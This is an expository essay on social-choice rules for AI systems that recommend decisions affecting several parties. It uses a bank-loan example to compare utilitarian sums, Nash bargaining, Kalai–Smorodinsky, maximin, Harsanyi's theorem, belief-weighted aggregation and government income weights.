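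d'Aspremont and Gevers separate two tasks that have the same mathematical form. A group may need to reach a compromise, or an observer may want to judge which outcome is best. If the recommender is predicting a deal that the bank would sign, the bank's power to refuse belongs in the calculation. If it is judging what would be best for everyone affected, that power may be part of what it should judge.

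Vineis and colleagues omit from their formula the restriction to actions that leave nobody below the disagreement point. Suppose the bank has already promised the full loan, so the designer uses that as the disagreement point. Refusal then changes the rewards by +0.50, −0.95 and −0.20. Without the restriction, refusal has the highest product, 0.095, because the two losses multiply to a positive number, even though it hurts both the applicant and the regulator.

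### Measuring from the best each party could get

In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a bargaining rule that also considers what each party could have hoped for. If $m_i$ is party $i$'s best available reward, the rule is

$$\max_a \min_i \frac{r_i(a) - d_i}{m_i - d_i}.$$

Each fraction measures how far an option moves a party from its disagreement point towards its best result, and the rule chooses the option whose lowest fraction is highest. With a disagreement point of zero, the bank gets 0.30 out of a possible 0.80 under the full loan, or 0.375. The lowest fraction is 0.60 under the smaller loan and 0.05 under refusal, so the rule chooses the smaller loan. If refusal is the disagreement point, the bank already has its best result there, so the formula divides by zero.

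Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced Nash's condition about removing options with a condition about adding them, which Nash's rule can violate. Under their condition, a party must not end up worse off when new agreements raise the most it could get at every level of the other party's reward.

Another approach imagines an ideal point where every party gets its best reward at once, and picks the action closest to it:

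$$\min_a \sqrt{\sum_i \bigl(m_i - r_i(a)\bigr)^2}$$

The ideal here is 0.80, 1.00 and 0.70, which no action achieves. The distance from this ideal is 0.510 for the full loan, 0.500 for the smaller loan and 0.996 for refusal. The smaller loan narrowly ranks first, even though its shortfalls add up to more than the full loan's, because squaring makes one large shortfall count for more than several small ones. The distance rule also requires the designer to compare shortfalls between parties.

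Both rules depend on options that may not be chosen. If a law required the bank to lend something, it could no longer refuse, and its best reward would fall from 0.80 to 0.50. The distance rule would switch to the full loan, at a distance of 0.224 against 0.400 for the other loan, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would give both loans 0.60. Both comparisons of the loans would shift against the bank, even though neither rule had recommended refusal.

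### The results and the effect of changing units

The last column of this table shows what happens when the designer multiplies all the bank's rewards by ten, including its disagreement point.

| Rule | Full loan | Smaller loan | Refusal | Recommendation | Bank's rewards × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.90 | 1.80 | 1.25 | Full loan | Refusal |
| Priority, exponent 0.5 | 2.322 | 2.318 | 1.750 | Full loan | Smaller loan |
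| Priority, exponent 0.45 | 2.376 | 2.378 | 1.826 | Smaller loan | Smaller loan |
| Nash product | 0.180 | 0.210 | 0.016 | Smaller loan | Smaller loan |
| Maximin | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.05 | Smaller loan | Tie between the loans |
| Leximin | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.05 | Smaller loan | Full loan |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky from zero | 0.375 | 0.600 | 0.050 | Smaller loan | Smaller loan |
| Distance from the ideal (lowest wins) | 0.510 | 0.500 | 0.996 | Smaller loan | Refusal |
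| Nash bargaining from refusal | Excluded | Excluded | 0 | Refusal | Refusal |

Changing one party's units never changes the action chosen by the Nash product, Nash bargaining or Kalai–Smorodinsky rules. Multiplying one party's rewards by ten multiplies every action's score by ten under the two Nash rules, which leaves their order unchanged, and the ten cancels out of the Kalai–Smorodinsky fractions. Priority with an exponent of 0.45 gives the same answer here only because of the particular numbers.

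This makes the three rules attractive to a designer who doubts that anyone can compare the bank's units with the applicant's. The two bargaining rules also ignore shifts, as long as the disagreement point shifts too. This is consistent with Sen's result that numbers without comparisons don't help, because these rules drop independence and use each party's reward at a third point when they compare two loans. The plain product uses a fixed zero for each party, which is extra information that Sen's result excludes. Ignoring units is a moral choice. If the applicant has ten times as much at stake as the regulator, a rule that ignores units can't take that into account.

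Most of the rules recommend the smaller loan, but their agreement is weak evidence for that choice because several of them belong to one family, and another designer could have listed more rules that resemble the sum.

### What people choose

Theory doesn't settle the matter, so some researchers have asked people which compromises they prefer. Moore and colleagues compared the sum with the Nash product by asking participants to advise an imaginary local health department. Each scenario had three groups of 33 people and three proposals, and participants picked the "best compromise". The proposals cut waiting times, travel times or the cost of a visit, or added years of life.

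In one scenario, the first proposal saves one group \$51 per visit and the other two groups \$1 each. The second saves one group \$1 and the other two \$101 each, and the third saves everyone \$51. The second proposal has the highest sum, 203 to the third's 153, but the third has the highest product, 132,651 to the second's 10,201.

The participants were US workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Only 646 of 3,239 people passed the chart-reading test required to take part. The main experiment had four conditions, with 102 participants in each. In one, participants saw only the numbers. In the others, they also saw a bar chart in which the option with the largest sum covered the largest area, a three-dimensional chart in which the option with the largest product had the largest volume, or both charts. In each condition, 216 answers came from scenarios where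 the rules disagreed and 132 from scenarios where they agreed.

Moore and colleagues gave the same scenarios to language models but replaced the charts with written descriptions of the calculations. The table shows the results for outcomes of 1, 51 or 101. Random guessing would give 33%.

| Who chose | Product's choice, when rules disagree | Sum's choice, when rules disagree | Shared choice, when rules agree |
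|---|---|---|---|
| People, numbers only | 54% | 17% | 42% |
| People, with charts | 67–76% | 11–18% | 64–76% |
| GPT-4, numbers only | 88% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-4, with descriptions | 83–93% | 0% | 45–65% |
| Claude 3 Opus, numbers only | 93% | 0% | 45% |

People clearly favoured the product's choice over the sum's, even when shown the chart designed to make the sum's choice look largest. The same trend appeared in a second set of scenarios with outcomes drawn at random between 1 and 101. Participants also preferred the product's choices to maximin's.

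The results for numbers alone are harder to interpret. Only 42% of answers matched the proposal that both rules recommended, so many participants were probably doing something other than adding or multiplying. Moore and colleagues don't think people multiply in their heads, and they leave open how people reach their answers.

GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus seemed to favor the product even more strongly, but they did poorly when the two rules agreed. GPT-4 could do the arithmetic when asked directly for the largest area or volume, so an inability to calculate doesn't explain its poor results. On the random scenarios, it beat chance in every condition. These models are long out of date, so the results are weak evidence of how current ones would choose. They do show that a model can make the same choices as people when two rules disagree without following either rule.

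Moore and colleagues also searched existing datasets for cases where the sum and the product lead to different recommendations. They found 1,521 among 98,694 cases from Value Kaleidoscope, a project that lists the values for and against an action, and the rate was about 1% or less in two other datasets. In one case, Owen wants to send flowers to his friend's girlfriend in the friend's name, to help the couple reconcile. Using the sum leads to a recommendation against sending them, while using the product leads to one in favor. Such cases are rare, but a system that makes millions of decisions would encounter many of them.

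### What intuitions can establish

Moore and colleagues cite a study by Bruner in which participants preferred maximizing the total to helping the worst-off, and similar results from Frohlich and colleagues. These studies compared the sum with maximin, so they don't contradict a preference for the product over the sum. Many people may want to give the worse off some priority, but not absolute priority.

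That still leaves a wide range of rules. Adding square roots favors \$51 for everyone in the health scenario, by 21.4 to 21.1, as does the product. But adding square roots favors the full loan, while the product favors the smaller one. Moore and colleagues also tested a sum with a penalty for inequality. At two moderate settings of the penalty, this rule's choice never differed from the product's in their scenarios, so we can't tell from the answers which of the two rules people had in mind.

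The wording may also have affected the results. "Best compromise" suggests that everyone should give something up, and the instructions for the language models said that several parties might have to accept a slightly worse outcome. Asking for the "best outcome" might have produced more votes for the sum. The health proposals also improved things for every group, so zero clearly meant no change and nobody could end up worse off. A bank, however, may expect to lose money on a loan, and participants who want equal savings for three groups of patients might not want equality when one of the parties is a bank.

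Even a perfect survey would show only what people find acceptable, not what is fair. If most people share an intuition, a bank has some reason to follow it, since applicants and staff will find its decisions easier to accept. The results also count against treating addition as the neutral default, which much AI research has done. But a designer who adopts the product rule because 54% of answers favoured it has chosen the rule by plurality vote, and would need to justify letting that vote decide.

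## Judging the argument that the rule must be a weighted sum

Harsanyi (1955) argued in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* that a recommender meeting a few mild-looking conditions must multiply each party's rewards by a fixed weight and add the results. If that is right, anyone who prefers maximin or the Nash product has to reject one of the conditions.

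### What the theorem proves

The conditions concern lotteries, because an action with an uncertain outcome is a lottery. Each party's preferences between lotteries must satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which give it a reward function $u_i$. The recommender's own ranking must satisfy them too, which gives it a function $u_0$. Finally, whenever all the parties are indifferent between two lotteries, the recommender must be indifferent too. It follows that there are fixed numbers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and $b$ such that, for every outcome $x$,

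$$u_0(x) = \sum_i a_i\, u_i(x) + b.$$

The constant $b$ never changes the ranking, and the numbers $a_i$ are the weights. The three conditions allow negative weights, so a recommender that tried to make the applicant as badly off as possible would meet all of them. *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (d'Aspremont and Mongin, 2008) and *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) explain which Pareto conditions rule out negative weights.

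| Condition | What the recommender must do | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | Be indifferent when every party is | Any sign |
| Semistrong Pareto | Rank $x$ at least as high as $y$ when every party does | Zero or positive |
| Strong Pareto | Also rank $x$ strictly higher if at least one of those parties does | All positive |

Hosoya (2023) points out in *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* that the weights may not be unique. If the shareholders' rewards are the same as the bank's, weights of 1 and 1 give the same totals as weights of 3 and −1. The stronger conditions guarantee only that at least one suitable set of weights has the right signs.

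According to Peitler and Schlag, Harsanyi's original proof contains a mistake, which later authors repaired in several ways. A graph can illustrate the argument for two parties, with the bank's expected reward on the horizontal axis and the applicant's on the vertical axis. The full loan is the point (0.30, 1.00), the smaller loan is (0.50, 0.60) and refusal is (0.80, 0.05). A lottery between two actions lies on the straight line between their points, so the lotteries together fill a triangle.

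Both parties are indifferent between two lotteries at the same point, so the recommender must be too. Its utility therefore depends only on position in the triangle. The recommender also maximizes expected utility, so its utility halfway between two points is the average of its utilities at those points, and at other fractions it is the corresponding weighted average. Utility therefore changes at a steady rate along every straight line. Drawn as a height above the triangle, it forms a flat, tilted surface, so it equals a fixed multiple of one coordinate plus a fixed multiple of the other, plus a constant. Those multiples are the weights, and Semistrong Pareto rules out negative ones because it doesn't let the recommender's utility fall as either party gains.

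In the drawing, a lottery with a 60% chance of the full loan and a 40% chance of refusal lies directly above the smaller loan, giving the bank 0.50 and the applicant 0.62. The theorem therefore rules out recommending the smaller loan to these two parties, because no weighted sum with positive weights can favor it over the lottery. Adding the regulator changes this, because the regulator gets 0.70 from the smaller loan and only 0.52 from the lottery.

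With all three parties included, the same lottery shows which condition maximin breaks. The worst-off party's expected reward is 0.30 under the full loan, 0.05 under refusal, and 0.50 under the lottery between them. Maximin therefore ranks the lottery above both the full loan and refusal. A recommender that maximizes expected utility can't do that, because the lottery's expected utility is a weighted average of the two actions' utilities and can't be higher than both.

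A designer could avoid this by applying maximin to the final outcomes and then averaging, but that would break the Pareto condition instead. Suppose two people can either each get a reward of 0.4 for certain or toss a coin that gives one of them 1 and the other 0. Both prefer the toss because their expected reward is 0.5. The lowest reward after the toss is always 0, so this version of maximin chooses the certain 0.4.

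Relaxing the Pareto condition slightly doesn't do much to avoid a weighted sum either. Nascimento considers a recommender that still maximizes expected utility but sometimes goes against a unanimous ranking. If its utility runs from 0 to 1 and it never goes against a unanimous ranking by more than 0.10, some weighted sum with non-negative weights matches its utility to within 0.05 everywhere.

The theorem does not determine the weights. If the applicant and the regulator each have a weight of 1, the recommendation is the full loan when the bank's weight is 1, the smaller loan when it is 2, and refusal when it is 3. Harsanyi's conditions allow all three. Requiring equal weights doesn't settle which to recommend, because doubling the bank's rewards and halving its weight leaves the recommendation unchanged. d'Aspremont and Mongin derive equal weights only by adding the condition that swapping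 the parties' utility numbers must leave the recommender indifferent, which presupposes that the numbers are already on comparable scales.

### Whether the numbers measure welfare

Amartya Sen and the economist John Weymark objected to calling Harsanyi's result utilitarianism. Utilitarians want to maximize total welfare, but Harsanyi's theorem adds up numbers that represent how people rank gambles, and these may differ from welfare. Suppose each party ranks gambles by the expected square root of its welfare, so that a welfare level of 0.25 counts as 0.5. Adding the numbers then means adding square roots of welfare, which gives priority to the worse off. Someone who rejects utilitarianism because it lacks this priority could therefore accept all of Harsanyi's conditions.

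According to Greaves in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Harsanyi never gave a direct answer. He complained that Sen would have us choose policies exactly as utilitarians do while refusing to call this utilitarianism, which he described as a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation".

Greaves offers Harsanyi a better defence. If someone asks for a cube twice as big, they might mean twice the side, twice the face area or twice the volume, and ordinary usage doesn't decide which. Greaves suggests that "welfare" was similarly unsettled before decision theory. People could say that one life was better than another, but nothing fixed how much better. On this view, Harsanyi could define the size of a gain by the gambles a person should accept for it, because there was no earlier, exact quantity he could have confused it with. This defends only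 how he measures each person's gains. Greaves accepts that the theorem, even read this way, supports a weighted sum of welfare but doesn't explain the weights.

The philosopher John Broome has suggested the bolder idea that amounts of personal good get their meaning in a way that makes their total equal the general good. The philosopher Jake Nebel disagrees and tends to think there is some independent way to compare people's welfare.

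Hosoya addresses the dispute with a second theorem, which Charles Harvey proved in 1999. Harvey's theorem also concludes that the rule must be a weighted sum, but its numbers directly measure how large an improvement each change is. Hosoya proves that if the conditions of both theorems hold, along with some technical assumptions, the two theorems' numbers must agree for every party. This could mean that gambles do measure welfare, but Hosoya thinks it more likely that one of Harsanyi's conditions is much stronger than it looks, since nothing in those conditions seemed to connect gambles with welfare.

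The objection matters in practice, whoever is right about the word. Harsanyi's theorem applies to rewards that predict how a party would choose between gambles. Vineis and colleagues wrote their reward functions from rules of thumb, and such scores may be reasonable guesses about welfare without predicting those choices. The theorem gives no reason to add scores that don't predict them.

### A fair coin

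In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to the condition that the recommender itself must maximize expected utility. Suppose a bank can fund only one loan, and two applicants, Ann and Ben, have equal claims to it. Each scores 1 with the loan and 0 without it.

| Action | Ann | Ben | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lend to Ann | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lend to Ben | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

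Under Harsanyi's conditions, a recommender that is indifferent between lending to Ann and lending to Ben must also be indifferent between either loan and a coin toss to decide who gets it. Diamond thought the toss was better than simply lending to Ann, because it gives Ben a chance, and most people probably agree.

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that welfare economists have no "special exemption from Bayesian rationality" and that people who decide for others should meet higher standards of rationality than those who decide for themselves. This reply is weak because Diamond was questioning whether expected utility is the right standard for treating others fairly.

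A more promising reply is to count fairness as part of the outcome. Losing a fair coin toss is different from being passed over because the bank simply picked someone else. If the loser of a toss scores 0.2 instead of 0, the toss has a total of 1.2 and wins under plain addition. The framework of Vineis and colleagues can accommodate this, because its rewards depend on the action as well as the outcome, and tossing a coin can be one of the actions. But the theorem then becomes less informative, because almost any preference for a procedure can become part of somebody's reward. The designer also has to decide how much being treated fairly is worth.

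Timing also creates a problem for Diamond's argument. Suppose Ann wins the coin toss. The recommender can give her the loan or toss again, and a second toss would again give Ben a chance. The natural answer is that Ben has already had a chance, but then the recommender has to take into account how the situation came about. That is close to what the previous reply proposed.

Equality in the results raises a separate difficulty. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) pairs Diamond's example with one that Roger Myerson published in 1981, which counts against this kind of egalitarianism. Suppose the bank might have money for two loans. It could toss a coin to decide whether to give loans to both applicants or neither, or it could toss a coin to choose which one gets a loan. Each applicant has a half chance either way, so a weighted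 sum is indifferent. Someone who dislikes unequal results would choose the first option, while someone who cares only about equal chances would have no preference.

*Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) keeps a Pareto condition but applies it to a planner who chooses at random. The rule still has weights, but each weight is the probability that a given person's own choice prevails. With equal weights, the planner tosses a coin between Ann's choice and Ben's.

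None of this shows that lotteries are better in general. Diamond's case depends on people having equal claims to something indivisible. In the original loan example, the bank, the applicant and the regulator have different kinds of claim, and few people would think it fairer to decide the loan by tossing a coin.

### When the parties expect different things

Harsanyi's theorem takes the probabilities as given, as in roulette. Many real decisions are more like bets on a horse race, in which people have their own opinions about the odds. The theorem does not carry over to such cases, and Mongin and Pivato (2016), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, regard this as a challenge to any use of it, including uses that don't aim to defend utilitarianism.

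To see the problem, suppose the bank and the applicant consider adding a clause to the loan that moves money to the bank if interest rates rise and to the applicant if they fall. Administering the clause costs each of them a little. The bank thinks rates will rise with probability 0.8, and the applicant thinks they will fall with probability 0.8.

| | Bank | Applicant | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in reward if rates rise | +0.20 | −0.22 | −0.02 |
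| Change in reward if rates fall | −0.22 | +0.20 | −0.02 |

Each party expects, by its own forecast, to gain $0.8 \times 0.20 - 0.2 \times 0.22 = 0.116$, so both want the clause. But the total falls by 0.02 whatever happens to rates. A recommender that gives them equal weights will therefore reject the clause on any forecast, even though both prefer it.

Changing the weights can make the recommender accept this clause. With a weight of 2 for the bank, it would accept if it put the chance of a rise above about 57%. But other bets would then cause the same problem. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser published an impossibility theorem for such cases in 1979, and Philippe Mongin added further results in the 1990s. Roughly, if the parties differ enough in both their tastes and their forecasts, no recommender can use a single coherent forecast and also respect every unanimous preference. If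 the Pareto condition covers only cases where every party strictly gains, the one exception is a recommender that copies a single party's preferences and ignores the rest.

Mongin and Pivato describe this as a conflict between judging a decision before the outcome is known and judging it afterwards. Both parties want the clause before they know what rates will do, but afterwards one will have gained less than the other has lost. A recommender can respect unanimity at both times if everyone shares the same probabilities, but it may have to choose between the two times if their probabilities differ.

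The argument for overruling the parties is that we can respect what people want without deferring to their forecasts. Greaves reports that Mongin and d'Aspremont argue that people are sovereign over their tastes, but that their beliefs about facts deserve no such deference. This seems right for the interest-rate clause, since at least one party must be badly wrong about the odds. The earlier example of the two duellists supports the same conclusion.

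A milder remedy is to respect unanimity only when it doesn't depend on conflicting forecasts. Itzhak Gilboa and colleagues showed in 2004 that a condition of this kind leads back to a weighted sum of the parties' utilities, calculated using a weighted average of their forecasts. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) discusses related results for recommenders that keep several forecasts at once, each an average of the parties' forecasts. An average may be the best available forecast when nobody has better information, but a bank with a well-tested model has little reason to average its predictions with the applicant's hopeful ones.

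### Weights that follow the better forecaster

The remaining way to avoid the argument's conclusion is to give up the single forecast. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) studied a machine that several people or organizations build to act for all of them. They asked what the machine should do if its builders have different beliefs and want a policy that can't be improved for one of them without making another worse off.

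In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects $0.9 \times 30 = 27$, so both prefer the second policy.

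No fixed weights can produce it. If Alice's share of the total weight is between one-third and two-thirds, the robot splits the cake whatever its colour. Bob gets the whole cake if her share is below one-third, and Alice gets it if her share is above two-thirds. At exactly one-third or two-thirds, the robot can choose between splitting the cake and giving it all to the person with more weight, but the other person then expects at most 20.

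Critch and Russell prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when, at every step, the machine maximizes a sum in which party $i$'s weight is

$$w_i \times P_i(\text{observations so far}).$$

Here $w_i$ is the starting weight, and $P_i$ is the probability that the party's original beliefs assigned to the machine's later observations, given the machine's actions. The machine also uses each party's beliefs to judge what would be good for that party. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, their weights are then in the ratio 0.9 to 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake scores $0.9 \times 30 = 27$, and splitting it scores 20.

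The proof resembles the drawing for the bank and the applicant. The machine can choose between policies at random, so the pairs of expected utilities it can achieve form a convex shape, and every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes some weighted sum. This sum is also the expected utility of an imaginary agent that doesn't know whether it lives in Alice's world or Bob's and treats the weights as the odds. As the agent makes observations, it becomes more confident that it lives in the world of whoever predicted them better, so that person's relative weight grows. If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, the ratio of their weights never changes, and the result is Harsanyi's sum.

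The weights can shift a lot. Suppose a recommender manages a loan month by month for a bank and an applicant who start with equal weights. The applicant thinks each payment will arrive with probability 0.95, the bank thinks the probability is 0.80, and both treat the months as independent. After twelve payments in a row, the applicant's weight is nearly eight times the bank's, since $(0.95/0.80)^{12} \approx 7.9$. One missed payment would then cut that ratio to a quarter of its value. If an event happened that a party had been certain was impossible, that party would permanently lose all its weight.

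Alice and Bob could both accept this deal before they see the cake, but the loser might not accept it afterwards. Critch and Russell note that such a deal works only if the parties remain willing to honour it once the bets are settled. They hope the method could make shared AI systems attractive to rival companies or countries that would otherwise race to build their own. But a country that has lost most of its influence over a powerful shared system has a reason to abandon it or try to seize control of it.

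The result also assumes that each party knows what the other believes and still disagrees. That may hold for two governments with experienced negotiators. A loan applicant usually knows much less about default rates than the bank does, so the applicant would tend to lose influence under this rule. The regulator has even less reason to agree to the rule, because the households it represents need credit just as much when its forecasts turn out wrong. Shifting weights make sense for parties who would knowingly have made the bet anyway, a much smaller group than the people affected by a bank's decisions.

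### Agreement in place of aggregation

Harsanyi's theorem has become a standard argument for building AI that serves the combined preferences of many people. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject that aim in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, with criticisms ranging from the data to the foundations.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues begin with the data developers collect. If users say they would enjoy a language model that writes copyrighted stories, adding up their answers may measure their enjoyment fairly well, but it leaves out the claims of copyright holders. The researchers would consider giving copyright holders a veto, whatever the majority wants.

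Their political objection is to a single powerful AI system that maximizes the satisfaction of all humanity. It would face the problems of central planning on an enormous scale. No developer with a realistic chance of building it has an incentive to make it impartial, and the attempt would concentrate so much power that the system would probably end up reflecting its creators' values.

Critics of the argument deny that rational people must have preferences that fit a utility function. Someone may be thinking clearly and still find two careers impossible to compare, and comparing preferences across people is harder still. If the stakeholders don't satisfy Harsanyi's axioms, his theorem doesn't apply to them.

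Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a contractualist alternative, in which the people affected negotiate standards for each kind of AI system according to its role. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, and an assistant would help its user without harming others. They favour standards that developers can justify to every stakeholder on grounds nobody could reasonably reject. For lending, banks, borrowers' groups and regulators might agree on which reasons for refusing a loan are acceptable.

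To the worry that people won't agree on standards, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that a system could follow standards people *would* agree to, and that people whose systems barely affect others can run separate systems. They also expect people to agree on standards much more easily than on one scale for everyone's preferences.

Defenders of aggregation can partly answer the point about incomparable options. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) proves that, for a finite population, a form of Harsanyi's weighted-sum theorem still holds even if people can't rank every pair of options. But the utilities are then no longer single numbers, so the sum may leave some options unranked, and a loan officer who needs a recommendation may not get one.

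Their best reply is that agreement doesn't remove the need to trade one party's gains against another's. A standard might forbid refusals based on ethnicity and loans that the applicant doesn't understand, and still permit both the full loan and the smaller one. Compared with the full loan, the smaller one is 0.20 better for the bank and 0.40 worse for the applicant, so the parties still need a rule for choosing between the two loans, and they might even agree to use a weighted sum. Asking what they would agree to also leads back to bargaining, where the bank's power to refuse can decide the result unless somebody first corrects for it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a fair agreement needs a fair starting position, but choosing that position settles much of what the weights would have settled.

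This reply works better for a bank than for a system that governs everyone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a strong case against handing all of humanity's preferences to one optimizer, and they allow aggregation rules as parts of a system held to other standards. An agreed list of unacceptable reasons would protect an applicant from some refusals that a weighted sum could lead to, but the loan officer would still need a rule to choose between two permissible loans.

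## Setting the weights

Harsanyi's theorem leaves the weights open, and in the loan example they alone can produce any of the three recommendations. If the weights of the bank, applicant and regulator are $w_B$, $w_A$ and $w_R$, the full loan beats the smaller one only if the applicant's weighted gain exceeds the other two parties' weighted losses:

$$0.4\,w_A > 0.2\,w_B + 0.1\,w_R.$$

| Weights (bank, applicant, regulator) | Full loan | Smaller loan | Refusal | Recommendation |
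|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-third each | 0.633 | 0.600 | 0.417 | Full loan |
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.550 | 0.575 | 0.513 | Smaller loan |
| 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.450 | 0.545 | 0.628 | Refusal |

About 53% of the possible sets of weights that add up to 1 result in the full loan, 29% in the smaller loan and 18% in refusal. The smaller loan can be recommended only if the regulator has at least 3.6% of the weight, because the bank and the applicant on their own would do better with a lottery between the full loan and refusal than with the smaller loan.

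The same weights can have very different effects under other rules. Multiplying one party's rewards by a constant doesn't change which option has the highest Nash product, so the weights have to be exponents. Raising the applicant's exponent to 1.5 while the others stay at 1 changes the recommendation from the smaller loan to the full one. Under leximin, a larger weight can hurt the party it is meant to help. Tripling the bank's rewards makes the bank look well off, so leximin switches to the full loan, the bank's least preferred option. A designer therefore has to choose the rule before the weights.

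### What "equal weights" can mean

"Equal weights" can mean at least three things. If each party gets equal weight, the bank, the applicant and the regulator get a third each, and the full loan wins. This result depends on how the designer divided people into parties, as adding a column for the shareholders showed.

Equal weights per person are harder to apply. The applicant is one person, while the bank has many shareholders and the regulator acts for millions of savers and borrowers. If the designer multiplied each column by the number of people behind it, the regulator would decide almost every case, and this applicant would get the smaller loan. But one loan hardly affects any single saver, so the regulator's 0.70 doesn't measure what each saver gains from the smaller loan. Treating people equally would mean adding up each person's own gain, and millions of tiny gains could total more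 or less than the applicant's large one.

Whether weights are equal also depends on how the rewards are scaled. Range scaling divides the rewards of the bank, the applicant and the regulator by 0.50, 0.95 and 0.30, which has the same effect as giving the original rewards weights of 2, 1.05 and 3.33. As shares of the total, these weights are 31%, 16% and 52%. Two designers could both honestly report equal weights, even if one used the original rewards and the other used range scaling, which gives the regulator more than three times the applicant's weight on the original scale.

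### Grounds for unequal weights

Giving more weight to whoever has more at stake would help the applicant, who may need this loan to open a business. But the unscaled rewards already include the stake, so an extra weight would count it twice. Weighting by stake makes more sense after range scaling, although the weights undo the scaling if the designer measures the stake by the range.

Need is a separate reason to give someone more weight, because a person can be badly off without having much at stake in a particular decision. It would also favour the applicant here, at least if the applicant is poor. But a fixed weight is a crude way to recognize need. The applicant's reward is 0.05 under refusal and 1.00 under the full loan, and with a weight of 2, the last part of that gain counts as just as urgent as the first. The square-root rule avoids this. A bank might also object that relieving need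 is the welfare system's job.

Weighting stakeholders by contribution favours the bank, which provides the money. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests that, in AI systems assembled from models that many people contribute, measuring each model's contribution could make it possible to weight decisions accordingly. One such measure is the Shapley value, which is the average amount a contributor adds on joining, taken over every order in which the contributors could join.

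The usual objection to weighting stakeholders by how much they contribute is that people can contribute only as much as their circumstances allow. In Stanford University's example of an assistant for peer reviewers, a senior professor with a light teaching load writes 800-word reviews, while a postdoc writes 400-word reviews at midnight after a long working day. Weighting them by volume would give the professor twice the influence, although the postdoc may be just as expert. The assistant would then suit the professor better, the professor would use it more, and the gap in their influence would grow.

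Setting weights by legal responsibility favours institutions, because the bank must answer for its bad loans and the regulator has a duty to protect borrowers and the financial system. But the duty to protect borrowers is a reason to give weight to borrowers' interests rather than to the regulator's own preferences. If the law forbids an action, the designer should remove it from the system's options, because the system might still recommend it even with a large weight against it.

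Weighting the parties by bargaining power favours the bank most, since there is no loan without its money. The practical argument for doing so is that a recommendation the bank ignores won't help the applicant. But a system that weights parties by their power will tend to recommend what they would have done without the system. As with the disagreement point, this approach is better suited to predicting a deal than to judging what is fair.

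### Weights in public policy

Governments have had to put numbers on some of these grounds. Cost–benefit analysis normally adds up gains and losses in money, and some governments let analysts give more weight to money that goes to poorer people. The standard formula is

$$w = \left(\frac{\text{median income}}{\text{person's income}}\right)^{\eta}.$$

The exponent $\eta$ is the elasticity of the marginal utility of income. If it is 1.3, the value of an extra pound falls by about 1.3% when a person's income rises by 1%. Someone with the median income always has a weight of 1.

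| Exponent | Half the median income | Twice the median | Ten times the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1.3 | 2.46 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| 1.4 | 2.64 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 0.35 | 0.03 |

Small differences in the exponent can decide whether a project goes ahead. Suppose a scheme gives £100 to a household with half the median income and imposes a £220 cost on a household with the median income. The weighted gain is £200 with an exponent of 1.0, so the scheme fails, but £246 with an exponent of 1.3, so it passes.

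The 2022 edition of the Green Book, the UK Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, used an elasticity of 1.3 to set income weights. *Green Book supplementary guidance: discounting* cites estimates of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5 for the same elasticity, and assumes 1.0 when comparing costs and benefits at different dates. The current edition, *The Green Book 2026*, includes distributional effects in its definition of social value. Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger* welcomed what it saw as stronger encouragement to use distributional weights where relevant.

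In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) introduced income weights with an exponent of 1.4 in its 2023 revision of Circular A-4, the guide that federal agencies follow when they assess regulations. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the revision came out on 9 November 2023 and applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024. The White House's *Executive Order 14192* (2025) launched a deregulation drive on 31 January 2025, and in February OMB rescinded the revision and reinstated the 2003 version. In April, OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) also restored the 1992 text of a companion guide for federal programs.

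The 2003 version of Circular A-4 asks agencies to describe who gains and who loses, but doesn't ask them to weight the amounts. Leaving the amounts unweighted gives every dollar a weight of 1, so richer people's preferences have more influence because they can pay more for the things they want.

*Why Office of Management and Budget's Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's* argues that applying income weights to property losses could be very inefficient, because the weights heavily discount losses to richer households. It also criticizes their effect on the valuation of risks to life. Richer people will generally pay more to reduce their risk of dying, and the weights treat everyone's life equally only if this exactly offsets the lower weight on a rich person's money. If willingness to pay rises too slowly with income to offset the lower weight, richer people get less protection.

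Choosing the exponent also requires judgement. In *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, Hammitt (2026) points out that every method of estimating how the value of money varies between people relies on strong assumptions, and concludes that someone has to judge what the weights should be. Hammitt also expects that, among people with the same income, older people would tend to get smaller weights, partly because they have fewer years left, which many supporters of income weights would probably not welcome.

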